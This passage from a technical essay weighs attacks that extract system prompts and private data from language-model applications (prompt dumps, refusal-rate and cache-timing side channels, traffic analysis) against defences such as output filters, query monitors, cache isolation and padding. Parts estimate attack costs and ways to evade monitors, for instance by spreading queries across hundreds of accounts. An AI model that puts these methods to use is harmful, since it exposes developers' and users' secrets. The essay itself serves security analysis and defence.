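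Some secrets, such as a diagnosis or a date of birth, stay useful to an attacker indefinitely, so T is effectively unlimited. System prompts fall in between. A developer may rewrite the instructions every few weeks but keep the same refund limit for years, and an attacker who has learned the limit can ignore the rewrites. But an attacker halfway through measuring a refusal rate may have to start again, because the new wording may change how often the model refuses.

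Cached text disappears much sooner: Anthropic offers cache lifetimes of five minutes and one hour. The cache attack by Sun and colleagues recovered eight words in 128 queries when each word had four candidates. At one query a second, that takes just over two minutes, within even the shorter lifetime. With 2,048 candidates per word, the same method would need about 49,000 queries, or nearly 14 hours at that pace. At 4,000 queries a minute, it would take about 12 minutes, too long for a five-minute entry but not for a one-hour entry.

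An attacker can sometimes continue after a cache entry expires. An application sends its system prompt with every request, so the prompt returns to the cache as soon as the next customer writes. A customer's question about a medical symptom, by contrast, may enter the cache only once. If the service renews an entry whenever a request matches it, the attacker's own guesses might also keep the text in the cache.

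An attacker who only watches cannot control how quickly information arrives. Someone who monitors encrypted traffic learns nothing more once the victim closes the chat, and someone who receives emails written with an assistant's help has to wait for the next one. By the earlier estimate, inferring one remembered fact takes about 48 such emails. At two emails a week, collecting them would take nearly six months, by which time an upcoming court date, for example, might have passed.

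### The volumes that attackers have reached

The largest documented campaigns against language models aimed to copy the models' abilities through distillation, not to extract hidden prompts. Distillation means training one model on the replies of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of covertly distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

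Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's total, the smallest, would have been enough to read 11 bits at 13,500 queries per bit. Moonshot's would have been enough to read the entire 95-bit code with a 1% risk of error.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes a later, far larger campaign. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak rate, the 3.3 million queries for the code would take little more than a day. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, but Anthropic is well placed to count its own traffic.

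The campaigns also show how attackers get around per-account limits. Anthropic describes commercial services that resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace banned accounts with new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests.

The three campaigns described in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, extracting a yes/no fact that takes 13,500 queries would require about 20 accounts, and extracting the whole code would require about 5,000. If each account cost $1 to open, this would add 0.15 cents per query, almost doubling the price of queries to Sonnet 5.5. Bans and identity checks therefore make attacks considerably more expensive, especially for long secrets.

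Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's new methods have since cut the data harvested through distillation by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* makes clear that this estimate refers to records of Claude's reasoning, so it doesn't show how many ordinary queries an attacker can still send. Even if exchanges had fallen by 99%, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still have involved 1.5 million.

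Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began. At 4,000 queries a minute, an account could send 480,000 in two hours, although the $500 cap would stop a Start customer after 250,000 queries of the size assumed here. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its safeguards block, so attackers can no longer assume that failed attempts are free. The company admits it doesn't know how long the new protections will work.

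Distillation is also an imperfect comparison because these campaigns could spread their queries across everything Claude does, and their traffic was a small part of a very large service. Someone extracting a hidden prompt has to send many queries to one application. If a help desk normally receives 1,000 messages a day, its owner would notice the bill for another million. Distillation can also produce a valuable new model, while few hidden prompts are worth a comparable effort.

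The gap between the two methods is smaller when an attack makes most of its queries to the public model. Fairoze and colleagues spent about $5,000 on training queries for their best attack on four-digit codes, after which reading each new code took only four queries. If the attack were used on 100 victims, the training would cost $50 per victim. Each victim would receive at most four messages, so even a limit of five messages a day would not prevent the attack.

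The attacker needs to know which model an application uses, although Fairoze and colleagues found that a decoder trained on one model sometimes worked partially on another. They tested random codes, but people often choose PINs with a pattern, such as a date. Such patterns could make a code easier to guess, or they could confuse a decoder trained on random digits.

### When a dump isn't available

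Attempting a direct prompt dump costs almost nothing. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues held about 53 conversations with each of the models that had resisted their earlier attempts. If each conversation had been a single query at Sonnet 5.5's price, they would have cost 11 cents per model. An attacker would therefore normally try a direct dump before a slow attack, unless they feared that obvious requests would alert the developer.

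A single-interaction dump would often work, since most models in that audit printed the secret code. For an application built on one of those models, slow extraction adds little danger. But the models that did not print it included several companies' newest flagships, which a developer with a valuable secret is more likely to choose. The average over all models therefore overstates how easy a dump would be against applications with valuable secrets.

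A model that refuses plain requests may still be open to a dump. Fairoze and colleagues tested this with an assistant that held a Social Security number. They first sent 350 direct requests to each of two models, and neither disclosed any part of the number. Their disguised attack, which took two messages, often obtained all nine digits. In cases like this, an attacker with a better request doesn't need thousands of queries.

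As training improves, extraction through many queries may become more effective relative to prompt dumps. Fairoze and colleagues compared versions of one open model, OLMo 3, from successive training stages. Before the model had learned to follow instructions, their decoder was left with 2.91 bits of uncertainty about a two-digit code. By the end of training, this had fallen to 1.37 bits. Most of the drop came from two stages, one that trained the model on example answers and one that rewarded verifiably correct answers. If other models follow this pattern, the training that teaches them to refuse a dump could also make their ordinary replies reveal more.

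One model is weak evidence for such a trend, and Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted both the direct requests for the code and the test with repeated fragments. No one has reported using side channels to extract a long code from a model that had resisted direct dumps. In theory, such an attack seems to need a manageable number of queries, but this assumes refusal rates of 50% and 52%, and a real model's rates may not differ at all.

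Another customer on a shared cache, an internet provider that watches encrypted traffic, or the recipient of an email that an assistant helped write usually has no practical way to request a dump. For these attackers, a side channel can be worth using even if it is slower than a dump would be.

Small facts are the other important exception, because smaller secrets take fewer queries to infer. A side channel that would take 38 days to reveal a long code might reveal a yes/no fact in an afternoon.

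A few queries are sometimes enough to extract a hidden value. If a refund limit is one of 16 round sums, a customer can find it in four queries by asking whether the assistant could approve a given amount and halving the remaining options each time. Even if the assistant never states the limit, each correct answer reveals whether the amount is within it.

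## What monitoring sees, and which defences work

If a customer finds a refund limit in four questions, the shop has nothing to notice. An attack that takes thousands of queries is easier to spot, but only by comparing the queries, since each may look ordinary. A direct dump puts the secret in a single reply in a recognisable form, but the attacker has it as soon as the reply arrives. Only an automatic check that runs before the application sends the reply can prevent the loss.

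### Searching replies for the secret

An output filter compares each reply with the hidden text and blocks the reply if the two overlap. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* recommends such an independent check rather than an instruction in the system prompt, because training can't guarantee that a model will follow the instruction.

Searching replies for an exact match works well when the secret is a random code. A reply almost never contains the code's 16 characters by chance, and translation leaves them unchanged. This filter would therefore have stopped the French translations in the audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues.

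Ordinary instructions are harder to protect. A shop's AI assistant has to quote the refund policy, so a filter that blocks every short phrase from the prompt would also block legitimate answers. A filter that blocks only long passages lets users extract the prompt in pieces. Translation, which worked on Bing Chat, can get past either filter because it changes nearly every word. Counting only exact matches can also make a leak look smaller than it is. When Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested their defence in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, the leakage score was at most 0.01 for exact matches but up to 0.09 for matching substrings.

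An output filter often can't detect inference attacks because the replies contain no hidden text for it to match. Fairoze and colleagues' decoder, for example, inferred facts about a user that never appeared in the replies.

A filter can help the attacker, because a blocked reply is a side channel. An attacker would need an estimated few thousand queries to work out a whole code from MiMo-v2.6-Pro's occasional refusals to repeat lists of guesses. If a filter blocked every reply containing a correct three-character fragment, the attacker would need only about 700. Finding the first fragment would take about 610 lists of 26 guesses, and finding the rest of the code would take fewer than 100 more queries, with no need to repeat any. If the filter blocked only fragments of eight or more characters, finding the first would take hundreds of billions of queries, but the filter would let seven-character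 fragments through.

Replacing a suspect reply can make blocking less obvious. Nayan and colleagues describe a defence called PromptKeeper, which tests how likely the model was to produce a reply and, if the result suggests a leak, generates a new one from a dummy prompt. The user then gets an answer instead of an error message. But an answer generated without the real prompt may differ noticeably from the usual ones, so an attacker might still detect the swap.

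### Judging queries together

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between defences that protect a prompt directly and defences that monitor queries. Monitoring involves learning how legitimate users typically behave and flagging behaviour that differs. Stateful monitoring does this across a whole series of queries.

Nayan and colleagues built a monitor of this kind, AdvGuard, to catch people who try many ways of requesting a system prompt. A small language model first scores each message by itself and blocks obvious requests. AdvGuard then converts each remaining message into a list of numbers e that represents its meaning, and compares it with earlier messages in the session:

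similarity(i, j) = (eᵢ · eⱼ) / (|eᵢ| |eⱼ|)

AdvGuard links a message to its closest match among earlier messages if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rewording one request builds up a cluster of strong links, but an honest user who asks for five versions of a cover letter may do the same. When a cluster is unusually dense, another model therefore examines the pattern of links and decides whether to block the session's latest message.

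In tests with four families of attack and five kinds of legitimate traffic, AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the legitimate traffic. It took about 33 milliseconds per query. It also detected almost all attacks from families absent from its training data.

These results support the premise for one kind of long attack, in which the attacker searches for a request that produces a dump. Nayan and colleagues exclude side channels and attackers who spread their queries over several accounts or sessions. Someone measuring a refusal rate would send the same question thousands of times. This should produce a very dense cluster, but nobody has tested whether AdvGuard would classify it as an attack.

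Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, monitored the traffic as a whole, so it doesn't matter which account sends what. Their detector takes a window of 1,500 queries and compares it with earlier honest traffic. It calculates

D = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the honest sample) − 2 · (average similarity between the two).

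If both sets of queries come from the same mixture of subjects, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. If some of the new queries form a group of their own, D rises. The detector, which needs no examples of attacks, averages D over 20 honest samples and flags the window if the result exceeds 95% of the values obtained by comparing honest samples with each other.

| Attacker's share of the window | Attacker's queries | Windows flagged |
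|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 75 | 59.0% |
| 10% | 150 | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 375 or more | 100% |

Six older methods that they adapted for comparison wrongly flagged between 7% and 17% of honest windows.

By these figures, a slow attack on a small application looks quite conspicuous. An attacker who needs 13,500 queries and sends 75 in each window would take 180 windows, and the detector would flag about 106 of them. Without an attack, it would flag about one window in 333. But on a service with 100 million queries a day, an attacker sending one query a second would contribute less than 0.1% of the traffic, far below the smallest share tested.

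The tests also used attacks that aimed to copy a model's abilities. Attacks whose queries resembled honest ones were the hardest to detect, and someone probing a refund assistant with questions about refunds would presumably be even harder to detect. A flagged window doesn't identify the attacker either, so an investigator still has to find the 75 suspicious queries among 1,500.

Monitoring each account separately makes an attacker easier to identify, but it can miss an attack spread across many accounts. If a monitor flags an account after 20 similar queries, an attacker can send 13,500 queries from about 700 accounts without being flagged. The provider then has to link the accounts, for example by payment details, network addresses or similar wording. Anthropic's reports on distillation show that a provider can link thousands of accounts, but even the smallest campaign in its February report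 involved over 150,000 exchanges.

### A thousand innocent users

Suppose a service has a million users, one of whom is an attacker, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent users. It will flag about 1,000 of them. Even if it always catches the attacker, a flagged user has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the right person. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

A · t / (A · t + U · f),

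where A is the number of attackers, t is the share of them that the monitor catches, U is the number of innocent users, and f is the false-positive rate. With 100 attackers instead of one, about 9% of the flags would be correct. If AdvGuard's highest false-positive rate, 3.4%, applied to individual users, it would flag 34,000 innocent people.

If there is only one attacker, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million for half of the flags to be correct. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the provider would have to monitor about three million honest users without a false alarm.

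A second test with the same false-positive rate would reduce the 1,000 innocent suspects to about one if its false alarms were independent of the first test's. But false alarms often have a cause that affects both tests. A teacher who asks for a hundred lists of random numbers, or a developer testing their own application, may look suspicious on any test.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the provider responds. Reviewing 1,000 wrongly flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours of staff time, and banning them automatically would lock out 1,000 customers. Limiting them to one message a minute would be a minor nuisance to most, but would stretch an attack of 13,500 queries from one account to more than nine days. A provider can therefore act on weak evidence if the action is mild and easy to reverse.

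### Attacks with no trail to follow

No monitor of this kind can detect someone who only records encrypted traffic, because the victim sends all the queries. Any queries the attacker sent earlier to train a classifier would have looked like ordinary questions.

Other attacks leave little or no evidence in an application's own traffic logs, even if those logs are complete. The queries that train a decoder go to the model's provider, and the guesses that probe a shared cache may be visible only to the company running the servers.

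### What a defence can change

An attacker learns at most N · I bits, where N is the number of queries and I is the number of bits leaked per query. A defence can remove the secret, reduce I or reduce N. The table ranks the options roughly by how hard they are to get around.

| What the defence changes | Examples | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The secret is no longer in the model's input | Keeping passwords in separate software, limiting which files the assistant can search | Attack the system that now holds the secret |
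| An observation no longer depends on the secret | Separate caches, refusals decided without access to the secret | Look for another side channel |
| An observation depends on it less clearly | Random delays, random padding | Collect more observations |
| Fewer queries are possible | Limits per account, bans | Open more accounts, or do most of the work elsewhere |

Query limits and noise work better together than either does alone, but they mainly protect long secrets. If each reply reveals 0.0018 bits and an account can send 3,000 queries a month, the attacker learns at most 5.4 bits a month. That is a small part of a 95-bit code but more than enough to reveal a yes/no fact.

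### Taking the secret out

OWASP advises developers to keep credentials and descriptions of users' permissions out of the system prompt, and to store both in systems that the model does not directly access. The travel planner that leaked its key to a mapping service could have requested directions through a separate program that added the key, so no prompt could have made the model reveal it. An attacker could still request maps through the planner, but couldn't take the key and use it elsewhere.

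Rules are different, because the assistant often needs to know them. OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt includes a daily transaction limit of $5,000. It recommends enforcing such limits in ordinary software, which is predictable and can be audited. A customer who learns the limit then can't exceed it by persuading the chatbot. OWASP also accepts that attackers will work out many of an application's restrictions just by using it, even if they never see the exact wording, so its advice is meant to limit the harm from inference and not to prevent it.

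When an assistant needs private documents, developers can still limit what it can access during each task. OWASP recommends using several agents with different permissions when tasks need different levels of access. In the earlier addiction clinic example, if the assistant on the public website had been unable to search patients' files, the former husband couldn't have inferred anything from them, however many questions he asked.

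### Refusals and probabilities that reveal nothing

If the secret has to stay in the prompt, the next best option is to make what the user observes independent of it. Giving every refusal the same wording helps, because it stops the model from explaining which guess was too close. But the model also has to refuse correct and wrong guesses at the same rate.

A separate filter with no access to the secret can't reveal it through its own decisions. AdvGuard examines only users' messages, never the system prompt or the replies, so its blocks can't reveal whether a guess was right. An output filter that compares replies with the secret could reveal this. The model behind AdvGuard still has the system prompt, though, and its refusals and wording may depend on that prompt.

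Withholding token probabilities is simpler and doesn't slow responses, although developers lose a way to measure a model's confidence. The provider also has to withdraw logit bias, because customers can use it to reconstruct the probabilities.

### Why doubling the noise is not enough

Random delays make it harder to tell whether a reply came from a cache, but attackers can average them out. Under the earlier formula, n = 4z²σ²/Δ², doubling the standard deviation σ only quadruples n, the number of timings an attacker needs.

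In the earlier example of a 200-millisecond difference, doubling the standard deviation from 100 to 200 milliseconds raises the number of timings an attacker needs from about 6 to about 22. To raise that number to five million, the provider would have to increase the standard deviation to about 100 seconds, which would make the service unusable.

Doubling the random delay may not even quadruple the number of timings an attacker needs. Suppose the service adds a delay chosen evenly between 0 and 2 seconds, and other variation is negligible. Averaging would take about 180 timings. But a cached reply has a 10% chance of arriving earlier than any uncached reply could, so an attacker who waits for one that early has a 99% chance of seeing it within 44 timings. Doubling the range of the delay would only about double that number.

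A provider could instead delay every cached reply until an uncached one would normally have started. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, object that uncached replies sometimes take very long, so cached replies would have to be nearly as slow as the slowest uncached ones to hide the difference. They cite a finding that caching can shorten the wait for the first token by up to 73%, and users would lose most of that reduction. The provider would still save the computation, but it would also have to stop reporting how many tokens came from the cache, since those reports reveal the match even with the delay.

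### What separate caches cost

Giving each customer a separate cache removes this side channel between customers, but the servers must then process the same text again for each customer. Chu and colleagues measured how much longer users wait for the first token with this separation than with a fully shared cache.

| Model and test | Extra wait with separate caches | Extra wait with selective sharing |
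|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B) | 2.3–8.9% | Not given |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.3–38.9% | Not given |
| Qwen3-235B, long conversations | 50.4% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, long conversations | 118% | 34.3% |

Giving each user a separate cache prevents more reuse when users have more text in common. In one collection of prompts that Chu and colleagues examined, 63% of the text could be reused between users and none within a single user's requests. In a collection of long conversations, 9% could be reused between users and 31% within a single user's requests, so separate caches would prevent much less reuse.

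The last column of the table shows the results for SafeKV, a system that shares only harmless text between users. It treats all new text as private at first. It then uses simple rules to detect things like phone numbers, a small language model to check what the rules can't settle, and the main model to classify the most difficult cases, which make up fewer than 8% of requests. Text that passes becomes available to everyone. The checks run in the background, so they don't delay replies. More than 94% of the time in tests, attackers could not reliably tell whether private text was cached.

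SafeKV also monitors who uses each piece of shared text. It divides the number of different users by the number of cache matches, so ten matches from two users give 0.2. If the pattern looks like probing, SafeKV makes the text private again. A false alarm only slightly slows replies to honest users. One passage of the paper describes the warning sign as a rise in this ratio for text that previously had few users, but another describes it as a fall. The difference matters because an attacker with one account lowers the ratio, while one who uses a new account for every guess raises it.

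Pennas and colleagues' system monitors how customers share cached prompts, without judging the content. For example, a cached prompt might contain a support assistant's standard instructions followed by a customer's name. When a second customer's request reuses the instructions, the system flags the point where the two requests diverge. Other customers can still reuse the instructions, but only the original owner can reuse the text after them. An attacker's first guess at the name can succeed, but all later guesses look wrong, even correct ones. Of the defences described here, this comes closest to a strict limit on useful queries, and an attacker can't get around it by opening more accounts.

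It allowed up to 70% more reuse than separate caches and reduced the wait by up to 30%. In simulated attacks on four collections of real prompts, it protected about 96% of them. Most of the failures were correct first guesses, which were possible for 1.5% to 5% of prompts, depending on the collection. SafeKV protected about 97%, but Pennas and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description, so the comparison may not be exact.

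To save more time, their system can switch off its protection when the server is so busy that cached and uncached replies take about equally long. This is risky on a service that reports cached tokens. Both systems also keep text that many accounts share, such as a popular coding assistant's instructions, in the common cache, so an attacker can still use that cache to confirm a leaked copy.

Companies that run their own servers may not separate users' caches at all. According to Pennas and colleagues, vLLM shares its cache between all users by default. After a security advisory in 2025, it began letting operators attach a value to each request, so that identical prompts match only if their values do too. Fahey proposes something similar for gateways, which would send the provider an identifier for each customer so that the provider could separate caches by customer. OpenAI already accepts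 a label that influences which server handles a request, but customers with different labels may still share a server.

### Padding encrypted traffic

A service can defend against someone who records its encrypted traffic by adding random text to each packet, sending several tokens at a time, or inserting fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three against their classifiers that recognise a conversation's topic. For GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect, adding random text lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Fake packets worked better for some other models. For one version of Grok, they lowered the score based on packet sizes alone from 90% to 72%.

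Fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic but didn't delay the real text. McDonald and Bar Or consider the extra traffic acceptable, because bandwidth usually matters less to providers than speed or computing power. Grouping tokens uses no extra bandwidth but makes the reply appear in jumps.

The researchers also judged that padding had probably reduced the risk below a practical level, but their own results leave room for doubt. Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4% in the main experiment, without the new padding, and about the same later with it. Even at 93.4%, they projected that an observer could find 5% of the target conversations without false alarms.

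Random padding has the same problem as random delays. The observer can't make the victim repeat a conversation, but a 500-token reply contains up to 500 packets, and much of the randomness averages out over them. Rounding is more reliable. If a service sent each reply in one piece and padded it to one of four standard sizes, the size could reveal at most 2 bits, however many packets the reply would otherwise have needed. The user would have to wait for the whole reply before reading any of it, and the waiting time would need rounding too.

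Stronger protection exists for web browsing, but it slows traffic and uses much more bandwidth. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* reports that Tamaraw, a defence tested on the anonymity network Tor, increased delays by 78% and bandwidth by 135%. Sending data at a constant rate more than doubled the bandwidth. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) argues that defences for language models also have to disguise the whole pattern of sizes, timing and bursts, because an attacker can combine any features left exposed. In its tests of identifying which model had replied, rewording users' prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

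OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defences between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or warned them. Other providers declined or didn't answer. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2025) examined seven common ways of building a chatbot application and found full defences in only one. For example, OpenAI padded the traffic of its own website but not the replies it sent to other companies' applications, and those companies usually couldn't add padding themselves. *NetEcho* reports recovering an average of about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations. The researchers counted a recovery as successful if it was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so many of the details may have been wrong.
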